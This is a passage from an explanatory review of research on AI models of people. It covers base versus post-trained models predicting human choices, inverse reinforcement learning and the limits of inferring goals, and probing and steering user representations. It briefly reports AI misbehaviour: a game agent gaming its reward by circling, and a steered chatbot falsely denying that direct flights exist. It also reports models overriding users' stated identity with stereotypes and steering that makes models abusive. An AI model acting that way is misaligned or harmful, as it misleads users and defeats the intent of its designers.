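| Instruction training, Qwen3 | 0.13 worse |
| Instruction training, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 worse |
| Adding facts about the participant | from 0.02 worse to 0.02 better |
| Training on behaviour (Centaur) | 0.28 better |

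The base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. Base models also got better from one Qwen generation to the next, so models are still learning about people in pretraining. The gap is growing because post-training now removes more of what they learn.

One possible explanation is that assistants are overconfident, like the model that gave every word a probability of 0.99. If that were the only problem, the answer they rate most likely should still be right as often as the base model's. Binz and colleagues tested this in experiments with a fixed set of possible answers and found that post-trained models were right less often, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

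The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports averages of 0.18 for language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts and errors from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If they are right, the text is less misleading than the gym example implies, because it contains enough human error for a base model to learn from, even though writers and editors remove much of it.

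The facts about participants, such as age, education, nationality and any clinical diagnosis, came in a short interview at the start of the transcript. They made no real difference, even in experiments on development, where age matters. This fits the poor results for demographic personas in other studies. A simpler reason may also be that the transcript shows everything the participant has done so far in the session, and after fifty responses, a fact like age adds little to that record of behavior. The result is therefore weaker evidence about simulations that rely on the persona alone.

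Centaur's gain, measured on experiments absent from its training data, shows that extra training need not make a model less human-like. The standard error is 0.10, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 0.28. The effect of extra training depends on its goal. Centaur's developers trained it to predict what people did, while an assistant's developers train it to give good answers.

### Where post-training helps

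Post-training makes predictions worse in some settings but not all. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people made in games that last several rounds. People had bargained over money, haggled over a price, decided whether to believe a seller, or played a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do best by cooperating. The researchers correlated the probability a model gave to each option with what people did. The base model's correlation was higher in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons.

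The result reversed when there was no history. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between gambles. They also won in the first round of the longer games, for instance by 61 to 32 in bargaining. From the second round on, base models won the bargaining comparisons by 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias toward predicting what people ought to do. In one-off games, people often do roughly what game theory recommends. Its recommendations had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, and post-trained models' predictions were closer to the recommendations than base models' were. Over several rounds, people start to bluff, bear grudges and take revenge, and the recommendations become poor predictors of their choices.

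A model can be too rational about gambles and still predict people's choices better than a less rational model, because people do take the higher average payoff most of the time. When Llama 3 70B began to reason, its predictions became more rational and also correlated better with people's choices. Post-training may likewise improve how a model ranks gambles while leaving its bias towards average payoffs in place, or even strengthening it.

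The paper explains how post-training could produce the bias with a formula for the usual form of training on human preferences:

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(reward/β)

The reward measures how much annotators like an answer, and β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. In an invented example, a base model predicts that 60% of people will accept a stingy offer and 40% will reject it out of anger. If annotators prefer acceptance by enough to make the difference in reward/β equal to 1.5, training multiplies the 60% by *e*^1.5, or about 4.5. After rescaling so that the two add up to 100%, the model predicts that 87% will accept and only 13% will reject. Training has not erased what the model learned, because anyone who knew the rewards could recover the original 40%.

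The formula describes the answers that annotators rate, and few annotators have ever rated a forecast of how strangers bargain. It can explain the results only if a preference for reasonable answers also affects predictions about unreasonable people. The experiments suggest that it does, but they don't show how.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found losses in every area of psychology. Negative log-likelihood penalises overconfidence, while correlation doesn't. Most Psych-201 transcripts also contain a long record of the participant's earlier responses, which makes them more like the later rounds of a game than the first. The results could both be true if base models are better at continuing a pattern of behaviour and assistants are better at judging a new problem with no record to go on.

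### Do assistants know people less well?

These studies support the claim that post-training makes models worse at continuing records of human behaviour, but not the stronger claim that a chatbot knows less about people than the base model it came from.

Psych-201 measures the probability a model gives to the next key a participant pressed. It doesn't measure how well the model can estimate the share of people who would fail to recognise "seaplane". An assistant might estimate that share quite well and still give the correct key a probability of 0.99 in the middle of a transcript. Similarly, a chatbot can choose the coin flip itself while correctly predicting that most people would take the $50. The scoring method also gave reasoning models no chance to reason before predicting a response.

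Explicitly asking models about people doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues did so, the models that reasoned still predicted choices that were too rational. In one version of their prompt, Shapira and colleagues told models to predict what a human would do, and base models still beat post-trained models in 105 of 108 comparisons on bargaining and price negotiation. But the post-trained models had to answer in one word. GPT-4, which is also post-trained, forecast the average effects of survey experiments about as well as groups of people did, so an assistant can use a good deal of knowledge about people.

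The losses that Binz and colleagues found are also small. If the penalties follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen penalty for the reasoning model would exceed one for the base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Base models have practical drawbacks that could easily outweigh this advantage. When Shapira and colleagues replaced their structured prompts with looser wording, the total probability that base models gave to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. Someone who asks a question in plain English may still get a better prediction from an assistant.

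Neither study could test the largest commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions. The available trends give little reason to expect the problem to disappear in models that large. The gap widened over four generations of Qwen, and in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games the base models' lead in correlation grew from 0.22 among the smallest models to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion parameters. But the trend over time comes from one company's models, and another company's post-training could have a different effect.

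Overestimating people's kindness is the less well understood of the two errors. Annotators probably prefer assistants that speak well of people, so post-training could be the cause, but neither comparison of base and post-trained models measured how they judge character. Researchers could test this by giving the St Petersburg interviews to a base model and to the assistant made from it. If both overrated people's honesty by the same amount, the cause would have to be the training text or what people choose to tell an interviewer.

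## Inferring goals from behaviour

A system could predict everything a person does and still be wrong about what that person wants. People's actions depend both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and a mistake about one can cancel out a mistake about the other. A shop can forecast its sales despite such mistakes, but an assistant needs to know what people want in order to help them get it, because they often fail to get it by themselves.

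Computer scientists use three terms to keep these things apart:

- A reward function states what a person wants, by giving a number to each action in each situation.
- A planner is the process that turns those wants into actions, including any biases and lapses.
- A policy is the result, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function and a program searches for the policy that earns the most reward. Engineers can easily get the reward function wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, one program never finished the course because it scored more by crashing around in circles. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, a program instead observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Copying the person's policy would also copy their mistakes,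 and the copy might fail in a new situation.

### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Suppose Aisha is on a diet but eats a slice whenever a colleague brings cake to the office. Each row of the table gives one explanation.

| What she wants | Reward for eating cake | Reward for refusing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 2 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Good health | 1 today, −3 later | 0 | Picks the higher total, but counts today's reward four times |
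| To avoid cake, which she hates | −2 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |

All three explanations predict that she eats the cake. But an assistant that orders food for the office should buy more cake if she loves it, and less if she wants to be healthy or hates it.

More observations can help. Suppose Aisha has to choose Friday's dessert on Monday, and she picks fruit. This fits the weak-willed Aisha who wants good health. On Monday, none of Friday's rewards is immediate, so cake is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her. An Aisha who loves cake, or who hates it and does the opposite of what she wants, would have picked cake.

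However, one can rescue either of the failed explanations. For example, perhaps Aisha loves cake but also enjoys looking disciplined when she orders. One can also take the explanation that fits, reverse the sign of every reward, and suppose that she always picks the lower total. The reversed explanation makes the same prediction as the original in every situation, so no observation of Aisha could tell them apart.

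An observer who sees a woman eat cake doesn't know her goals or her beliefs, since she may think the cake is sugar-free. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for AI systems. Several models of the world can fit the same observations of an agent, and they may imply different actions once circumstances change.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such a rescue is always possible. They assume that a machine already knows a person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. Even if Aisha wanted nothing except a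 yacht, a planner that always has her eat office cake and order fruit on Mondays would account for what she does.

A machine that acted on Aisha's behalf without further assumptions would take a large risk. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result, which measures loss as the gap between the reward she gets and the most she could have got. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make this loss at least half the worst possible loss.

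Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out implausible explanations of behaviour, like the yacht one, by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists normally would. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They construct three absurd explanations that fit any policy.

| What Aisha wants | How she chooses |
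|---|---|
| Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | Does what she does regardless of reward |
| Exactly what she does: 1 for each action she takes, 0 for all others | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| Anything but what she does: −1 for each action she takes, 0 for all others | Picks the lowest immediate reward |

Any explanation that fits Aisha's behaviour contains a full description of it, because running the planner on the reward function produces her policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines of code to that description, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

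A sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify how strong each of Aisha's biases is and when it operates. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose a description of Aisha's behaviour takes a million bits, an absurd explanation adds 100, and a sensible one adds 10,000. A standard preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so it would favour the absurd one by a factor of 2^9,900.

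The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Observing people's behaviour can reveal at most their policy.
2. Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner.
3. Behaviour can therefore reveal what people want only together with an assumption that favours some explanations over others.
4. A preference for simplicity is not enough, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.
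5. A machine therefore needs some other assumption about what people want or how they pursue it, and it can't get this from behaviour alone.

The claim about simplicity is the easiest to attack. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, and they argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are complex. The conclusion doesn't depend on that argument, though. Reversing both the planner and the rewards takes only a few extra bits in any ordinary language, so simplicity can't distinguish what Aisha wants from its exact opposite.

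Observing people in more situations doesn't remove the need for an assumption about how their behaviour relates to their goals. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design the agent's environments, and if the agent always maximises its reward and generalises perfectly to new environments. The paper describes such behaviour as unlikely for agents built on language models, and it is no more likely for people.

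### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Researchers usually supply the missing assumption in the form of noisy rationality. This is the rule from the experiment with sweets, that people usually choose what they value most, with a number β added:

P(*a*) ∝ *e*^(β*Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the total reward a person can expect from action *a*, including later rewards, and β measures how rational the person is. The person chooses at random if β is zero and almost always chooses the best option if β is very large.

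With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + *e*^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their values. Suppose Aisha chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. This fits β = 1 and a gap of 1, since 1/(1 + *e*^−1) is 0.73. It fits β = 2 and a gap of 0.5 equally well, because her choices determine only the product of β and the gap.

This matters when an assistant has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, though not when it is only deciding which drink to bring Aisha. For example, the office may be able to afford only one machine. If Tom chooses coffee 73% of the time, his preference looks as strong as Aisha's. But if Tom chooses carelessly, with a β of 1, and Aisha carefully, with a β of 2, his preference is twice as strong as hers.

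A β of −1 and a gap of −1 also give 73%. With these values, Aisha prefers coffee but tends to choose what she likes less. Researchers rule this out only by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pursue what they want. That assumption is sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine can't get assumptions of this kind from behaviour.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats all mistakes as random. Suppose Aisha wants to avoid cake but gives in on 73 of 100 occasions. A program that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 tests whether eating cake is worth 1 more to her than refusing it, or 1 less. Each slice she eats multiplies the odds that it is worth more by *e*, and each refusal divides them by *e*. After 73 slices and 27 refusals, the odds are *e*^46, or about 100 billion billion to one, in favour of the wrong conclusion that eating cake is worth more to her.

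Chatbot developers face the same problem in post-training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats learning a reward model from human feedback as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons between answers. If annotators keep choosing the longer of two answers, they may want more detail, or they may be skimming and mistaking length for quality.

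### When the assumed model of people is wrong

Nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check whether a program has inferred it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose reward functions they had chosen. They began with the standard equation for a rational planner, in which the value of a situation is the best available sum of immediate reward and later value. They changed one part of the equation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and a dislike of losses. They then measured how much probability a program assigned to the true reward function after watching each simulated person.

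Programs that wrongly assumed noisy rationality did very badly, sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. But programs with the correct model of the person's irrationality often learned more than they could have from a rational person. This was true of seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at least at some strength.

In a driving simulation, a driver who planned well ahead merged between two other cars whether or not she cared much about speed, so her behaviour revealed nothing about her preferences. A program inferring her preferences from four possible sets typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, the same as a random guess. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. From her behaviour, the program typically gave the true preferences a probability of 50%.

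Aisha's weakness could be informative in the same way. If she walks home the long way to avoid a bakery, a program that accounts for temptation can infer that she wants to avoid cake and doesn't trust herself near it, since a perfectly rational person with the same goal would walk past the bakery.

A program can infer people's goals better by modelling their irrationality, even if the model is imperfect. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

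A program can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed a larger, cheaper one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, some errors of this kind did no harm on average, but the worst led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth.

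Any model of people will contain some errors, so it matters how much small errors distort the goals inferred with it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one hopeful one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. However closely a model matches people's behaviour, one can invent a person who differs from it only slightly but for whom the program would infer a badly wrong reward function. This invented person departs from the model at exactly the actions the program observes, which would be an unlikely coincidence in practice.

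The hopeful result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the forward divergence used earlier to compare real and simulated users, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant *c* is larger when choices depend more sharply on rewards. Under this formula, halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the reward.

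The limit holds only if choices respond to rewards in an orderly way. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. People may sometimes break this condition. A student may study harder the more an exam matters to him, until it matters so much that he is too anxious to study.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program based on near-perfect play therefore wrongly estimated where they were trying to land. Its estimates improved steadily, with no sudden large errors, as the researchers made its model of the player more realistic.

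This is encouraging, but Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one correct reward function, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues' limit depends on a condition that need not hold. A developer may not be able to tell whether it holds for real users.

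### Learning people's biases from data

A program might learn people's biases even if researchers can't list them all. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. Simulated people, some rational and some biased, moved around small maps towards rewarding squares. The network learned how they planned, inferred which squares they valued, and then planned its own route. The researchers scored the network by the share of the possible reward its route obtained.

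Researchers tested two ways to get around the impossibility result. One network was first trained on 7,000 examples that included the rewards, so it could learn how people choose moves to get what they want. Another started from the assumption that people are rational, then adjusted both its model of how people plan and its estimate of the rewards. Averaged over 12 simulated people, the first network obtained about 90% of the possible reward and the second about 86%. A network that assumed throughout that people are rational but make random errors obtained 80%, and one that assumed perfect rationality obtained 67%.

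The results for one simulated person, who always chose optimally, show that how well a method predicts a person can differ greatly from how well it understands them. The table compares each method's accuracy in predicting this person's moves on new maps with the reward it obtained.

| How the program modelled the person | Moves predicted | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation for a rational person | 25.7% | 98.1% |
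| Network trained first on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network that started from rationality | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The best predictor of the person's moves inferred almost nothing about what the person wanted. It could explain the moves with any combination of planner and rewards, and the combination it learned predicted well but had the wrong rewards. Its score was 2.6% for each of the 12 simulated people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on whose moves it was given. The exact calculation predicted few moves partly because several moves were often equally good, and it could not determine which one the person would pick.

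Using a network also reduced the reward, since the exact calculation obtained about ten percentage points more than either network with a useful assumption. But the exact calculation had the advantage of a correct model of this person. With some of the simulated people who made random mistakes, it obtained less than 10%. Shah and colleagues conclude that programs will need to combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

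### Would unlimited data help?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that inferring what people want from their behaviour would remain hard even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagined a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of experiences, which would cover everything observation could reveal. The task is to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants. He called this the easy version and thought nobody knew how to solve it.

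Christiano's reason is that the usual way to improve a model is to make it more accurate, and this table is already perfectly accurate. A machine that followed it would do exactly what the person does, mistakes included. To do better, the machine would need to know which of the person's choices are mistakes, and it can't learn that just by predicting them more accurately. Christiano suspects that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals is no easier than describing human behaviour completely.

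He accepts that simple assumptions about error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about what a good decision would be.

One possible reply is to treat people as rational within the limits of their ability to calculate. Easy decisions would count as better evidence of what they want than hard ones. Someone who picks the cheaper of two identical loaves probably wants to save money. If she then picks the more expensive of two complicated mortgages, she has probably misunderstood them. This approach helps with mistakes that come from difficulty, but it doesn't explain why Aisha eats cake and regrets it, because refusing cake requires no calculation.

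### Shared assumptions and plain speech

People infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Since the impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. For example, a friend who sees Aisha sigh over her empty plate assumes that she has ordinary wants and that people can be tempted.

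Language models could learn these assumptions from novels and advice columns, in which people constantly judge who gave in to temptation and who got what they wanted. This is a good practical answer to the theorem, although it doesn't refute it. Writing an advice column is also behaviour, and a model can learn from it only that people would call Aisha weak-willed. Someone still has to decide that the model should treat this judgment as correct.

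*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) combines the two approaches. A language model proposes what a person might be thinking and estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each possibility. A separate calculation then works out how probable each possibility is, given those actions. In Aisha's case, the model might suggest hunger, politeness to a colleague, or a lapse in her diet, and would probably leave out the yacht.

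However, people do not always share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Shared assumptions can also be wrong. If people expect others to be more rational than they really are, as the research on gambles suggests, a machine that copied this expectation would too often conclude that people want whatever they get.

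Aisha can also say that she wants to stop eating cake. Suppose that 90% of dieters who really want to stop would say so, as would 30% of those who don't, because it sounds good. If both groups are equally large, her statement raises the probability that she wants to stop from 50% to 75%. If all dieters would say it regardless of what they want, her statement is no evidence that she wants to stop. A machine therefore needs a model of how people report their wants. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can't check such a model directly, because they would first have to know what people really want.

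False statements about wants are harder to detect than false statements about behaviour. When Tom told an online forum that he went to the gym three times a week, the gym's entry log could have shown that he didn't. If he says he wants to go that often but doesn't, the log can't show whether he is lying, is mistaken about himself, or wants to go and fails. Even sincere reports are unstable, since the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values.

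Changing preferences are a different difficulty, because people may report what they want sincerely and correctly each time. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. When the 30 days are up, some of them would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. An assistant could hold them to their earlier choice or let them take the $100, and they might regret either. More data about what they say won't settle which choice should count. They can ask the assistant in advance to ignore any later change of mind, but someone still has to decide whether that request is binding.

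A person may also seem to change when they are only learning. Someone who orders an espresso once and never again may always have disliked bitter drinks without knowing it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this case, where a program observes only the actions of a person who is still learning how to get what they want. Early actions can be poor choices, so a program that assumes the person is competent from the start will misread them.

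These replies make everyday cases manageable. When someone says she wants to stop smoking, buys nicotine patches and complains after each relapse, a machine that starts from ordinary human assumptions can infer her goal about as reliably as a friend can. The replies help least when words and actions conflict and people disagree about which to trust.

### Experiments on reading motives

Recent experiments have tested whether language models infer an individual player's motives in a game. The human benchmark comes from the Social Prediction Game, in which people predict another player's choices. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* reports that people do this by working out stable motives such as greed and dislike of risk.

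In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave this game to several recent language models. The best models predicted players' actions nearly as accurately as people did. But these models' accuracy did not improve over the rounds, which suggests that they learned little about the individual player. A model could predict this well just from knowing how most players choose.

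The researchers also tested whether models could apply what they had learned about a player's motives to a different game, the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Someone who has seen a player act greedily elsewhere might expect him to shirk when an inspection seems unlikely. People carried over what they had learned, but the models did not. Predicting choices in a new game is a better test of whether a model has inferred a motive than predicting more choices in the original game, because a player's motives should carry over even if his habits do not.

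*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results from the same type of game. The 67 human participants and the models all played the employee for 150 rounds, against a program that anticipated how players would react to its choices. Some models also played with a prompt that made them predict the employer's move before choosing. The table shows average payoffs per round.

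| | Ordinary prompt | Predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | – |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the special prompt, did about as well as people. But Gemini and DeepSeek also earned much more with the prompt, although they predicted the employer's moves no better than chance. A higher payoff is therefore weak evidence that a model understands its opponent. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

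In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents that reasoned at different depths, and it did better than people. The rules reveal that the opponent wants to win, so GPT-5 had to infer only the opponent's planner, whereas Shrestha and colleagues' models also had to infer motives. The results also show little about how well models read people, because the opponents in both of Sohail and colleagues' games were computer programs, although the human participants believed they were playing against a person. Testing the same models on both tasks would show whether motives are harder for them to infer than strategies, or whether the models Shrestha and colleagues tested were just less capable.

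## What models represent internally about people

Good results in a game are weak evidence that a model keeps track of another person's mind, so researchers also look inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A network has an internal representation of a property, such as the user's age, if some pattern in these numbers varies with the property and later steps of the computation use that pattern. A network without such a representation can still guess well about people, for instance by matching a question to similar ones in its training text.

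### Reading and changing internal activity

To find out whether internal activity varies with a property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activity. It multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

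Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and a probe for "this user is over 64" had learned weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A message that produced the activity (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses this kind of probe on Llama 3.3 70B to score how willing a simulated person is to take risks.

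Researchers can test whether the network uses the pattern by steering the network, which means changing its activity while it runs and checking whether its output changes. They often push the activity along the probe's own weights. Pushing the example two units towards "younger" moves it to about (−0.29, 1.39), and the probe's estimate falls from 82% to 5%. The arithmetic guarantees that fall, so researchers check whether the chatbot now gives the user a different answer.

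They need this second step because a network may contain information that it never uses. A user who mentions her grandchildren has revealed roughly how old she is. Any network that preserves her words preserves that clue, and a probe could extract it even if the network never uses it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites two further problems. Probes can score well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and a complicated probe can learn to work out the answer by itself.

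### Representations of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user in Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had no real conversations labelled with facts about the users, so they used language models to write 13,900 conversations in which the imaginary user had a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and trained probes on the model's activity at the last word.

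To steer the model, the researchers trained a second set of probes on its internal activity at the end of the user's last message. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They got two answers to each question, one with the activity pushed towards one kind of user and one with it pushed towards the opposite kind. They then had GPT-4 identify which answer was meant for which user. Random guessing would be right for about 15 of the 30 questions.

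The table also includes a comparison by Garg, who trained ordinary classifiers to predict the same attributes from the words and letter sequences in the conversations, without access to the network.

| | Words alone | Probe | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 30 of 30 |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 28 of 30 |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 30 of 30 |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 29 of 30 |

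The probes' accuracy looks impressive until one sees the first column. Garg proposes measuring a probe by how much of the available room for improvement it covers:

share covered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is what simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what a perfect reader of the full input could predict. If the ceiling is set at 100%, the gender probe closed about a quarter of the gap between floor and ceiling, and the education probe did slightly worse than predictions from the words alone. Probes on Llama 2 did much better at locating places around the world. The spelling of a place's name explained 61% of the variance in location, and the probes explained 70–77% of the rest.

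Chen and colleagues argued that their probes detected more than wording, because accuracy rose in deeper layers. But deeper layers also combine clues from more of the conversation, which could produce the same rise. The imaginary users were also written to reveal their attributes, so the conversations were a poor test. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user.

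The steering results are better evidence, since a list of words can't explain why changing the chatbot's internal activity changed its answers. In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers pushed its activity in the direction associated with a user of low socioeconomic status, it falsely claimed that there were no direct flights, so the direction affected more than tone.

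Even so, steering shows what the network does when someone changes its internal activity, which may differ from what it does normally. The change could work like adding "on a tight budget" to the prompt. To test whether the network normally uses the information about status, researchers could erase that information from the activity and see whether rich and poor users then get the same advice. If the advice still differed, the network would have to be relying on something else, such as the users' wording.

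### Stereotypes, moods and intentions

A representation can affect a chatbot's answers and still be wrong about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined conversations in which users mentioned things stereotypically associated with a social group. It used both probes and the models' answers to questions where the user's background mattered. All the models it tested inferred demographic traits, especially gender and race, from the stereotypes when the user had stated none. For some groups, the models did this even when users had said at the start that they belonged to a different group.

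If Tom says he is a man and later asks about knitting patterns, a model that then treats him as a woman has given a statistical association more weight than his own statement. The association may be accurate on average, but his statement should have settled the question. Steering the model's internal activity towards the user's actual group counteracted the stereotypes, which suggests that the biased representation contributed to the biased answers.

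Newer work covers more traits and uses stricter controls. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) looked for 13 user attributes in three open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It compressed each model's internal activity into a shorter list of numbers about the user, and probes could predict the attributes from this list almost as well as from the full activity. For steering, it subtracted the average activity for one kind of user from the average for another, then compared the effect of pushing the activity along this difference with the effect of pushing it in random directions. This comparison is needed to tell whether an answer changed because of what the direction represents or because any disturbance would have changed it.

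Emotions can also be read from a model's internal state. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that simple probes could distinguish the emotions in a text, and that steering could change the emotion of a rewritten text in several languages. But this research concerns emotion that writers put into words. A chatbot that represents the anger in "I am furious about this bill" may still miss the anger of a customer who writes only "noted".

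Representations of intention may matter most for safety. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites research in which personas such as "selfish" changed how likely a model was to answer harmful questions, depending on how the network interpreted the user's intent. The survey also warns that steering towards joy can make a model less careful about privacy, and that steering towards anger can make it more abusive. A direction labelled "joy" therefore affects other behaviour too, so successful steering doesn't prove that the label is right.

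*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found directions in Llama 3.3 70B's activations that predicted the personality scores of described characters. Steering the model along these directions shifted its questionnaire answers, but other information in the prompt could easily override the effect, so a researcher who wanted to simulate a cautious investor could not rely on steering alone.

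### Beliefs that differ from the facts

A model can often infer facts about a user, such as age or gender, from a few words. Representing another person's false belief is harder, because the belief contradicts what the text presents as true. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A child who expects Maxi to look in the blue cupboard has separated Maxi's belief from the facts. The general ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to people is called theory of mind.

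In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such a separation in Mistral 7B. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher's contents and trained two probes on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor would believe it.

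| | The pitcher contains almond milk | The pitcher contains oat milk |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and she believes it | False, and she doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | True, but she doesn't believe it | False, but she believes it |

Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance on whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Garg's objection is weaker here than it was for users' ages. Neither "sees" nor "almond" indicates by itself whether Noor believes the statement, and a classifier that only added up such clues could get at most three of the four cases right. The network must have combined what Noor saw with the content of the statement before the probe read the result.

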